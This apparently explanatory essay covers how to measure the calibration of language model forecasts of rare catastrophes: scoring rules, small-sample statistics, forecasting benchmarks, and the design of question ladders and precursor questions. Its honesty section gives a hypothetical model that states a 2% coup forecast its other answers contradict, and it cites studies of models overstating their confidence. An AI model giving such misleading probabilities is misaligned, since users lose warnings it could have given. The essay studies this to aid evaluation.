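# Measuring Language Model Calibration on Rare, High-Stakes Questions with Few Resolved Outcomes

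## What calibration means for events that almost never happen

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 2% chance, about 2% of them happen. Language models will give a probability for a pandemic, a war or a major accident when asked, and anyone who means to act on that number needs to know whether to trust it.

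Suppose an analyst asks a model in January for the probability that an influenza pandemic will begin that year, and the model answers 0.5%. If no pandemic begins, the analyst learns almost nothing about the model, because that outcome was also likely under a forecast of 0.05% or 5%. A pandemic would give the analyst reason to doubt the forecast but wouldn't prove it wrong, since events with a probability of 0.5% happen about once in two hundred tries.

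The model's answer is a probability forecast, a number between 0 and 1 for an event that will either happen or not. The analyst's question is resolved once its stated rules determine an outcome. For example, the rules might specify which health agency's declaration counts and the deadline for making it.

### Ten questions, three forecasters

Ten volcanoes show signs of unrest, and a forecaster is asked whether each will erupt within the year. Of past episodes of unrest at similar volcanoes, 40% ended in an eruption. Those episodes are the reference class, the set of cases used to calculate the base rate. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the event happened, here 40%. This year four of the ten volcanoes erupt.

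| Forecaster | Forecasts for the four that erupted | Forecasts for the six that did not | Eruptions implied | Mean Brier score | Mean logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% each | 40% each | 4.0 | 0.240 | −0.673 |
| B | 60%, 60%, 60%, 20% | 60%, 60%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 4.0 | 0.200 | −0.587 |
| C | 90% each | 60% each | 7.2 | 0.220 | −0.592 |

Forecaster A knows only the base rate. A is perfectly calibrated but lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. B is also calibrated and has some discrimination, because three of the five volcanoes B put at 60% erupted, as did one of the five at 20%. C ranked every volcano that erupted above every volcano that did not, which is perfect discrimination, but C's probabilities add up to 7.2 eruptions when only four occurred. Lowering those probabilities would fix C's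 calibration, whereas A would need new information about the volcanoes to discriminate between them.

The last two columns show the two standard scores, where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Logarithmic score = *y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)

A lower Brier score is better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it is never above zero, and nearer zero is better. If C gave a volcano a 90% chance of erupting and it erupted, the Brier score for that forecast is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the logarithmic score is ln 0.9, about −0.105. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a test of language models on prediction-market questions, compares each model with a constant forecast at the base rate, because such a forecast can score well when most questions end the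 same way, as A's result shows.

Both scores are proper scoring rules, meaning that their expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability it believes. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the forecaster believes *q* and reports *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The reported probability *p* affects only the first term, which is zero when *p* = *q*. The expected logarithmic score, *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), is also highest when *p* = *q*. Many natural-looking scores lack this property. For example, the absolute difference between *p* and *y* has the expected value *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*), so a forecaster whose belief *q* is below one half does best by reporting zero. Using this score would reward forecasters for assigning zero probability to every rare catastrophe. Near zero, the logarithmic score penalizes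 a confident miss much more than the other proper score does.

### Calibration belongs to a set of forecasts

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives a definition that suits small samples because it needs no infinite series of trials. Forecasts for a finite set of questions are calibrated if their sum equals the number of events that occur:

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ = *y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ.

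For the pandemic forecast alone, the left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0 or 1, so the two cannot match, however good the forecast was. Two hundred forecasts of 0.5% add up to 1, so they match if exactly one of the events occurs. Calibration on a set depends on how many of the events occur, not on which ones. Many evaluators use a stricter version that also requires a match within each group of forecasts with the same stated probability. Forecaster B passes that test as well.

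Calibration describes a set of forecasts, so a single forecast can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. *The knowability of the future* examined about one million resolved contracts from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price can be read as a probability. Across the whole set, events happened about as often as the prices implied.

A surprising outcome also has to be judged as part of a set of forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, recalls that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous list of open questions in mathematics, within the year. One such surprise is consistent with good calibration, because events given a 5% chance should happen about once in twenty forecasts. Alexander bases the case against the forecasters on a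 run of errors in the same direction, year after year, about the speed of AI progress. Such a run is stronger evidence than a single surprise, though errors that share a cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent errors.

Someone has to choose the set, and the probability assigned to a one-off event depends heavily on that choice. Höltgen gives the example of the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. They presumably took the number from statistics on women with a particular genetic mutation. Doctors who grouped patients by other traits would have used a different reference class and perhaps reached a different number, and one patient's later health could not have shown which doctors were right.

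An unprecedented event has no past cases. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives an estimate that can't be checked against a historical rate, because there is no record of earlier civilisations that built advanced AI. An evaluator can still check the same model's forecasts on resolved questions that resemble the unresolved one. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which uses language models in place of expert panels to estimate risks such as the discovery of a new software exploit, treats this as a necessary condition and disqualifies the method if its estimates don't match the observable answers on similar tasks. Even when they match, someone must still argue that the resolved questions are similar enough to the unresolved one.

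Stakes also matter when choosing which forecasts to assess together. Höltgen proves that if forecasts are calibrated within each group of events that matter equally, then a decision-maker who adds up expected gains and losses gets the true total. Calibration over a mixed set doesn't guarantee this. For example, a hundred forecasts of 2%, fifty about train delays and fifty about dam failures, imply two events. If two occur, the whole set is calibrated. But if both are dam failures, twice as many dams failed as the forecasts implied.

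### Calibration and honesty

A forecast is honest if the stated probability is the model's own estimate. A usable working definition of that estimate is the probability implied by the model's other behaviour: its answers to related questions, its choices when something depends on the event, and the spread of its answers when an evaluator repeatedly asks the same question.

A model might answer 2% whenever someone asks about a coup in the coming year, because 2% is the historical rate for the countries in question. But for one country, everything else the model produces implies that a coup is likely. For example, it advises a company to move its staff out and puts a high probability on the army closing the airport. If coups continue at the historical rate, the model's stated forecasts are calibrated. The 2% forecast for that country is still dishonest because it contradicts the model's other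 answers, and the user there does not get the warning the model could have given.

A second model might answer 10% to questions about reactor accidents, give the same answer across repeated samples and rephrased questions, and offer insurance advice that fits that probability. If such accidents happen in 1% of cases, the model is honest but its forecasts are ten times too high. More outcomes would expose this error, but outcomes alone would never expose the first model, because its forecasts match them.

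Researchers have measured both kinds of gap, mostly on questions with known answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) had small models answer a ten-choice exam and state their confidence in words. The models got 16% to 29% of the answers right, but their stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy, so they were poorly calibrated. Their stated confidence was also 25 to 60 points higher than the probability they assigned internally to their chosen answers. This second gap bears on honesty, although the internal probability may not be what the model believes. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) compares each assertion in an answer with other answers the same model gives to the same question. It counts a firm assertion as unfaithful if the other answers contradict it, whether or not the assertion is true.

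### Three kinds of rare event

Work on language models and rare events covers three different things under similar names.

**Events in the world** are the pandemics, wars and accidents from the opening example. They happen outside the model, and each question has only one outcome because nobody can rerun the year.

A model's own success or failure at a task is much easier to study, because an evaluator can set a thousand tasks in an afternoon and check every one. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 programming tasks, then had them try. All of them overestimated their success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would not. Like forecaster C, these models had some discrimination but poor calibration. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic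 Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found agents that predicted they would succeed 77% of the time but succeeded only 22% of the time. Failure was common in both experiments, but it would be a rare event for a system that succeeds 999 times in a thousand and whose user wants to know which attempt will fail.

**Rare outputs** are things a model will very seldom produce, such as a particular harmful reply. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) compares estimating their probability to estimating the accident rate of commercial aircraft. The probability is a property of the model, and enough sampling would reveal it. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion, which would take too many samples to estimate directly. One method breaks the event into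 stages and multiplies together the probability of each stage given the earlier ones, so four stages of one in a hundred give one in a hundred million. Such small probabilities matter at scale, because an output with a probability of one in a million will turn up about ten times in ten million conversations.

Good calibration on one kind of question does not imply good calibration on another. For example, a model may accurately predict which programs it can write but poorly estimate how often wars break out.

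### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports that the best AI systems are now about as accurate on ordinary questions about the world as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, the institute's running test of AI forecasters, uses dataset questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices, and market questions, which come from prediction platforms. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions. In the overall comparison, a test of the hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters are equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values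 were between 0.14 and 0.16. These values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they do not show that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has a stake in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone and seldom updated, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. The institute uses a statistical extrapolation to cover the two-year gap, which it lists among its caveats. It planned a new superforecaster round for the fall of 2026.

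Good Judgment also suspects copying. In an earlier ForecastBench analysis, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been given. Like the coup forecasts above, a copied price can be well calibrated without being the model's own estimate. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, checked the ForecastBench entrants with enough resolved market questions and found that 442 scored worse than the price they had received. After a correction for the number of tests, no entrant demonstrably beat the price, and neither did the superforecasters.

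FutureEval, a series of tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus, avoids the stale baseline by comparing AI systems with professional forecasters each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (two-sided p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 1.25 points in the spring and by 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so only the best systems came close to matching them.

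It is unclear how far these results apply to catastrophes. Alexander considers AI forecasters equal to or better than top humans on traditional questions, but identifies how their success decays on other kinds as the open problem. Both contests contain few questions like the analyst's. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) uses 500 resolved, news-driven market questions drawn from ForecastBench. Of these, 15% resolved yes, thirty times the rate in the pandemic forecast. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the resolved questions lean toward the shortest horizons. FutureEval's spring season had 297 scored questions, according to Metaculus, all due to resolve between January and May 2026. If every question had concerned an event with a true probability of 0.5%, we would expect only one or two of the events to happen. Errors at very low probabilities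 barely change average scores over ordinary questions, so a system that forecasts 0.5% where 5% would be right could keep its place on either leaderboard.

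## Working out what a small sample can show

Before asking a model any questions, an evaluator can calculate how much they could learn from the set. For rare events this is often very little, and it is better to find that out at the start than after waiting a year for outcomes.

### When none of the events happens

Suppose a model gives low probabilities to *n* independent events, and none of them happens. If each had the same true probability *p*, the chance that none would happen was (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. With any higher *p*, at least one event would have happened more than 95% of the time.

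(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If an event hasn't occurred in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. With no events in 300 cases, the bound is 1%, and a bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 cases. The rule became well known in medicine through a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. They gave it for samples larger than 30.

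*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the bound as a cautious estimate of the rate can lead to worse decisions later. Its alternative is a Bayesian estimate, which combines the data with a prior, a distribution describing what was known beforehand. The choice of prior matters a great deal when there are no events. After 300 cases without an event, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.33%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard way to represent ignorance, gives 0.17%. The paper therefore recommends a prior that contains real information about the event.

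Adding several upper bounds together gives too high a bound on the total, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes as compounding pessimism. Suppose an evaluator checks 300 cases for each of ten kinds of accident and sees no accidents. The 95% upper bound on each rate is about 1%, and the ten bounds add up to 10%. But if the ten rates added up to 10%, the evaluator would have expected 30 accidents in the 3,000 cases. The correct 95% upper bound on the sum is about 1%.

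### When a few of them do

The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval applies the same reasoning to any number of events *k* and gives both a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit is the rate at which *k* or more events would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which *k* or fewer would. The table compares this interval with the usual error bar, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

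| Events in 100 questions | Exact 95% interval | Usual 95% error bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 3.6% | 0% to 0% |
| 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% | −1.0% to 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 7.0% | −0.7% to 4.7% |
| 4 | 1.1% to 9.9% | 0.2% to 7.8% |

The upper limit in the first row is 3.6%, although the rule of three gives 3%. GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains the difference. With no events, the interval's lower limit is zero, so it excludes no values at that end, and a nominal 95% interval really gives 97.5% confidence. Its upper limit is close to 3.7/*n*.

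The usual error bar relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples are roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against using this error bar for language model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests of models whose true accuracy could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% error bars contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

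Rare events are a much harder case than that average. If the true rate is 1%, a set of 100 questions produces no events 37% of the time, and the error bar then has zero width and misses the true rate, so its real coverage is about 63%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that behaves well in small samples, and they consider the exact interval somewhat too wide. With no events in 100 questions, the choice hardly matters, because all three upper limits lie between 3.5% and 3.8%.

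### How many questions it takes to catch an error

Suppose a model gives a probability of 1% to each of 100 independent events. If these forecasts are correct, the chance that none of the events occurs is 0.366, that one occurs 0.370, two 0.185, three 0.061, and four or more 0.018. An evaluator who accepts at most a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the forecasts are too low needs to see at least four events, because three or more would occur 8% of the time even if the forecasts were correct.

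If the true rate is 3%, the probability of four or more events is only 0.35, so the test misses a threefold error about two times in three. Lowering the threshold to three events would catch the error 58% of the time but raise the false alarm rate to 8%.

The next table gives the number of independent questions needed for a 90% chance of catching an error, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. The numbers apply when every question has the same stated probability and the true rate is higher. They are calculated from the binomial distribution and rounded to two significant figures.

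| Stated probability | True rate twice as high | Three times as high | Ten times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 | 33 | 2 |
| 1% | 1,200 | 390 | 52 |
| 0.1% | 12,000 | 3,900 | 530 |

The top right figure is so small because a tenfold error at 10% means every event happens. Elsewhere, each tenfold fall in the stated probability multiplies the number of questions needed by roughly ten. The power of the test depends mainly on the number of events the forecasts imply. Detecting a twofold error takes about twelve implied events, a threefold error about four and a tenfold error about half of one. An evaluator whose questions have various small probabilities can add up those probabilities and compare the total with these figures, as long as the suspected error multiplies all the probabilities by about the same factor.

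Overstated risks can be harder to detect than understated ones. If a model gives a 1% forecast and the true rate is 0.1%, the evaluator can notice that events are missing only if the forecasts implied several. Meeting the same standard of proof then takes about 470 questions, compared with 52 when the forecast is ten times too low. With 100 questions at 1%, no result could show that the forecasts were too high, because even if they were exactly right, there would be no events more than a third of the time.

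Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest for people and AI systems, has about fifty questions, and it attributes much of each result to luck. Two of the ten people in the spring 2026 top ten were also in the top ten in the intermediate summer standings. If fifty questions were each forecast at 1%, there would be no events 61% of the time if the forecasts were right and 22% of the time if the true rate were 3%.

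### What medicine asks for

Researchers who test clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of some outcome, have worked on this problem for longer. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from a large set of patient records and examined how the measured performance of six published models varied. They recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. If a language model gives each event a 1% chance and is right about that rate, it would take about 10,000 questions to get 100 events.

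That is far more than in the table above, because the table concerns detecting a large error, whereas the clinical researchers want to measure performance precisely. The calibration ratio, the number of events that occurred divided by the number the forecasts implied, shows how precision depends on the number of events. For rare, independent events, its approximate 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by exp(1.96/√*k*) to the ratio multiplied by it, where *k* is the number of events. With 100 events that factor is 1.22. With four it is 2.7, so a measured ratio of 1 would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.7.

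Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, report rules of thumb of 100 events and 100 non-events for summary measures, and 200 of each for a calibration curve, which plots observed frequencies against stated probabilities. To show how smaller samples can mislead, they took a model that predicts deterioration in covid-19 patients, assumed it was perfectly calibrated, and simulated 100 studies, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. For patients whose stated risk was below 5%, the curves showed observed risks from about 0 to 30%, so a single study could have made a perfectly calibrated model look badly wrong.

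Riley and colleagues regard the rules of thumb as only a starting point, since precision also depends on how the stated probabilities are spread. They prefer to choose the width of the interval first and then calculate the sample size needed. For the covid-19 model, with an event rate of 43%, they wanted the interval for the calibration ratio to be 0.22 wide. By a standard approximation, the variance of the ratio is (1 − *f*)/(*nf*) when the true ratio is 1, where *f* is the event rate and *n* is the sample size. Under that formula, their target requires about 420 patients. The same width at an event rate of 1% would require about 31,000 questions.

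Few evaluators of rare-event forecasts will ever have 31,000 resolved questions, or even 10,000. They can still hope to detect errors of threefold or more, and they should say in advance that the test cannot detect smaller ones.

### Questions that share a cause

All of these figures assume independent questions, but forecasting questions often come in clusters. One war can determine the answers to twenty questions about sanctions, refugees and oil prices. The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would provide as much information as the correlated ones.

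Suppose *n* questions fall into clusters of *m*, each outcome has variance *v*, and any two outcomes in the same cluster have correlation *r*. The number of events in one cluster then has the variance

*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)*rv* = *mv*[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].

Independent questions would give *mv*. The correlation therefore inflates the variance by the factor in square brackets, and dividing by it gives the effective sample size:

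effective sample size = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].

With 400 questions in 20 clusters of 20 and a correlation of 0.1 within clusters, the effective sample size is 400/2.9, or about 138. This is well short of the about 400 independent questions needed to catch a threefold error in forecasts of 1%.

A correlation of 0.1 is strong for rare events. If two events each have a probability of 1% and their correlation is 0.1, then once one has happened the probability of the other is 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99, or about 11%. Writing more questions about the same twenty subjects helps little, because as the clusters grow, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds the number of clusters divided by *r*, here 200. Adding twenty questions about a new subject increases the effective sample size more than adding another fifty about the first twenty.

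The formula matches the variance of the count but does not give the exact chance of seeing no events. If none of the 400 events happened, the rule of three applied to 138 questions would give an upper bound of 2.2% on the event rate. A fuller calculation, which draws a separate event rate for each cluster from a beta distribution (a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1), gives about 1.4%. The naive bound, which treats all 400 questions as independent, is 0.75%.

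Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions in a similar way. They tested the clustered standard error, a common correction that adds the products of deviations within each cluster to the variance, and found that its intervals still had the wrong coverage in small samples. When no events occur, the correction fails because every deviation is zero, which makes the corrected error bar zero too. An evaluator planning a rare-event test therefore has to assume a value for *r*, preferably a pessimistic one, and repeat the calculation with a few others.

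### What one surprising event proves

Sometimes an evaluator has little more than a single striking outcome. Alexander, for example, recalls a summer 2026 forecast of a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the equations can sometimes "blow up". On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

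Suppose a rival had given the event a 30% chance, compared with the forecasters' 5%. The likelihood ratio is the probability the rival gave to what happened divided by the probability the forecasters gave, 0.30/0.05 = 6. An evaluator multiplies this ratio by the odds they gave beforehand that the rival had the better forecast. If they thought the two equally credible, they should now give the rival an 86% chance of having the better forecast. If they had given the rival a 10% chance, they should now raise it to 40%, and would still favour the forecasters.

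A ratio of 6 in the rival's favour is moderate evidence. A rival who had been certain of success would have gained a ratio of 20, the maximum possible. A year without a solution would have favoured the forecasters by 0.95/0.70, or 1.36, so about six such outcomes would cancel the one success.

The Riemann proof adds little to this because the question had already resolved in September. Even if forecasters had given separate probabilities for the two problems, the outcomes would have been far from independent. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges* that OpenAI took up Navier–Stokes because of rumours that Anthropic was close to solving it. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had already helped find a partial solution to that problem. Both results also followed from the same rapid improvement in the models.

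The size of the miss also depends on the resolution rules. The word in Alexander's summary is "solve", and in that sense the event happened. But the Clay Mathematics Institute awards its prizes only after a solution has been published in a peer-reviewed journal and two more years have passed. In early December neither result had won a prize, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

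A similar question used the institute's acceptance as its test. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) put it to a panel of experts and superforecasters. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the two-year rule led him to answer 2% for 2027, though he gave 40% for 2030. A proof from late 2026 cannot meet that rule by the end of 2027. His 2% will therefore probably score very well, even though AI solved two of the problems before the deadline.

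### Choosing the case afterwards

The ratio of 6 is valid only if the evaluator would have reported the question whichever way it resolved. Alexander listed the 5% forecast among the forecasters' failures on 19 November, more than two months after the Navier–Stokes announcement. If the year had passed without such an announcement, few people would have written about the forecast.

Reporting only the events that happened can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the forecasters give 5% to each of twenty independent events, the rival gives 30% to each, and one event happens, which is the expected number under the forecasters' probabilities. An essayist who writes only about that event can accurately report odds of 6 to 1 for the rival. Including the nineteen events that didn't happen multiplies that 6 by nineteen factors of 0.70/0.95, which gives odds of about 55 to 1 for the forecasters. Such an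 event is easy to find, since even if the 5% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, at least one of the twenty events will happen 64% of the time.

Forecasts about the Millennium problems also include cases where the event did not happen. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, asked on Metaculus whether this would happen before July 2025. The community forecast was 1%, and the deadline passed without a solution. If the 5% forecast counts against forecasters in general, this one must count slightly in their favour.

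The choice of which forecasts to include can reverse the conclusion. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, collects forecasts from the previous 18 months and finds that most underestimated the speed of progress, including his own 7% forecast for a Millennium-type result by the end of 2027. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks "the loudest public predictions", five of which had been settled by early September. Only one, about the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true, and the other four had predicted faster progress than occurred. Loud predictions tend to be bold, so a list of them will contain many that overshoot.

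Todd's evidence is better than a list of failures because part of it comes from questions that the Forecasting Research Institute set in advance. He scores five of his own forecasts on those questions. Three outcomes fell within his stated ranges, and in the other two cases he predicted slower progress than occurred. But he attributes his early errors largely to doubting that the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue. If that shared cause gave his five results a correlation of 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

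## Building a set of rare-event questions that will resolve

Fixing the questions in advance stops an evaluator from picking cases to suit a conclusion, but it doesn't ensure that enough events occur to measure calibration. A question about a catastrophe will almost certainly resolve no, and detecting even a threefold error in the forecast probabilities takes about four expected events. An evaluator can observe more events by asking many questions about smaller, more local versions of the catastrophe, some of which will happen.

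### From one catastrophe to 2,400 questions

One possible target is a month in which armed conflict kills at least 10,000 people in one country. The definition has to be precise enough that two strangers would agree on whether it happened. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program publishes a best estimate of deaths in fighting where at least one side is a government. The question can specify that estimate, the country, the month and the day the evaluator will download the data. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, has a similar question about deaths from conflicts and protests in the Asia-Pacific region in 2026. It specifies the database and the first and last weeks that count, and includes a note that the database labels each week by its first day.

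The evaluator next chooses a reference class, which here is the set of countries the questions cover. One workable rule is to include every country with a recorded conflict death in the previous five years. Suppose this rule, reapplied at the start of each of the last five years, selects 50 countries a year, or 3,000 country-months in total. If conflict killed at least ten people in 210 of them, the base rate is 7%. Including all 195 or so countries might give 215 such months out of 11,700, a base rate of 1.8%. The wider class would fill the test with questions about places like Iceland, which any model can answer. The narrower one leaves out the five months of fighting in countries that had been at peace, and users may most want warning of those wars. An evaluator can report both base rates, but should fix the list of countries before collecting any forecasts. Adding a country because a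 war broke out there during the test would inflate the observed rate.

Fifty countries, twelve months and four thresholds (10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 deaths) make 2,400 questions. Conflict researchers already divide their forecasts by place and period. Hegre (2025) describes a challenge in which teams forecast monthly deaths for each country and for each cell of a fine geographic grid. *CAST methodology* describes forecasts updated weekly by ACLED, a group that records conflicts and protests worldwide. Its model predicts counts for each region, country and period, using a method suited to counts that are mostly zero.

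Those zeros show the limit of splitting a year into shorter windows. Using months gives twelve times as many questions, but the total number of deaths stays the same. A war that kills 12,000 people evenly over a year passes a threshold of 10,000 for the year but not for any month. Shorter windows mainly bring results sooner and test whether the model can tell when the danger rises. Most of the extra events come from adding places and lowering the threshold.

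### Climbing the ladder

Here is one year of results for a hypothetical model, with 600 country-months at each threshold. The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events.

| Deaths in the month | Average forecast | Events implied | Events observed | Calibration ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 8% | 48 | 51 | 1.06 | 0.79 to 1.40 |
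| 100 or more | 2% | 12 | 14 | 1.17 | 0.64 to 1.96 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.4% | 2.4 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.26 to 3.65 |
| 10,000 or more | 0.05% | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 12.3 |

The bottom rung is informative, but the top one provides almost no information. The true intervals are also wider than these because wars last for months. With a correlation of 0.3 between the months in each country, the 600 country-months have an effective sample size of only about 140. The four rungs are not independent tests either, since a month with 12,000 deaths resolves all four questions as yes.

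To see what would connect the bottom of the ladder to the top, write the top forecast as a chain of steps:

8% × 25% × 20% × 12.5% = 0.05%.

The model predicts that a quarter of months that reach ten deaths will reach a hundred, a fifth of those will reach a thousand, and an eighth of those will reach ten thousand. The observed shares for the first two steps match well, at 14 of 51 (27%) and 3 of 14 (21%). None of the three months that reached a thousand deaths went on to reach ten thousand, but this would happen 24% of the time even if the true share were three times the model's figure.

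Inferring calibration on the most severe events from the lower steps of a ladder therefore requires assuming that the model is as accurate about the last step as about the steps below it. This is plausible if large events are small ones that lasted longer or spread further, but the assumption fails if a different mechanism drives the larger events. Outbreaks in which people catch a virus from poultry can kill ten or a hundred people, but a pandemic needs a virus that spreads easily from person to person, so a model could forecast these outbreaks well and pandemics poorly. The use of nuclear weapons would cause the same problem on the conflict ladder.

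An evaluator can test the assumption one rung down by predicting the thousand-death result from the two lower rungs and comparing it with the actual result. In the table, the predicted ratio would be about 1.1 and the actual ratio is 1.25, but with only three events the test was very unlikely to fail. Evidence from human forecasters gives some reason for caution. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that crowd forecasts were well calibrated overall but systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

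A track record on lower rungs may also fail to show whose forecasts to trust on the top one. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined forecasts about threats to humanity that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 shorter-term questions that resolved by mid-2025. Their estimates of the risk of human extinction differed widely, and the results on the shorter-term questions gave little reason to prefer either group's estimates.

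### Precursors and near misses

Some catastrophes, such as damage to a reactor core from overheating, have no small version and are too rare to provide many outcomes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission deals with this through its accident sequence precursor programme, which began in 1979. Analysts review equipment failures and other incidents at American reactors. They take what went wrong as given and use a risk model of the plant to calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. If a fault went undiscovered for some time, they instead calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage. An incident counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

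In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. No accident followed, but the commission's analysts estimated that the plant's faults had added about six in a thousand to the probability of core damage.

The sum of these probabilities estimates how many accidents the incidents would cause on average. For example, suppose 1,000 reactor-years produced 40 precursors that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an accident, and two that each had a 5 in 1,000 chance. The sum would be 0.004 + 0.010 = 0.014 accidents, or 1.4 per 100,000 reactor-years. The estimate is still fragile because two incidents account for most of the total, but it uses 42 observations, while a count of accidents would have used none.

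The evaluator can split a language model's forecast into the probability of a precursor and the probability of an accident given the precursor. Outcomes can test the first part, because questions like "Will the commission report a significant precursor next year?" will resolve, as will questions about aircraft that pass too close to each other or laboratory workers who catch the pathogen they study. The second part still depends on an engineering model, so a forecast that matches the sum of the precursor probabilities matches the engineers' estimate, which could be wrong.

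Precursors mislead when the catastrophe has different causes. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had taken falling injury rates as a sign that its processes were safe, according to the independent panel led by James Baker. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions. Counts of near misses also rise when staff become more willing to report them, which may happen just as a plant gets safer. The response to a near miss can also lower the risk it revealed. After Davis-Besse, the commission ordered inspections of reactor lids at similar plants. Before adding a precursor to the set, an evaluator should be able to say which steps lead from it to the catastrophe and whether reporting rules or repairs have changed the relationship between the two.

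### Questions written from the news

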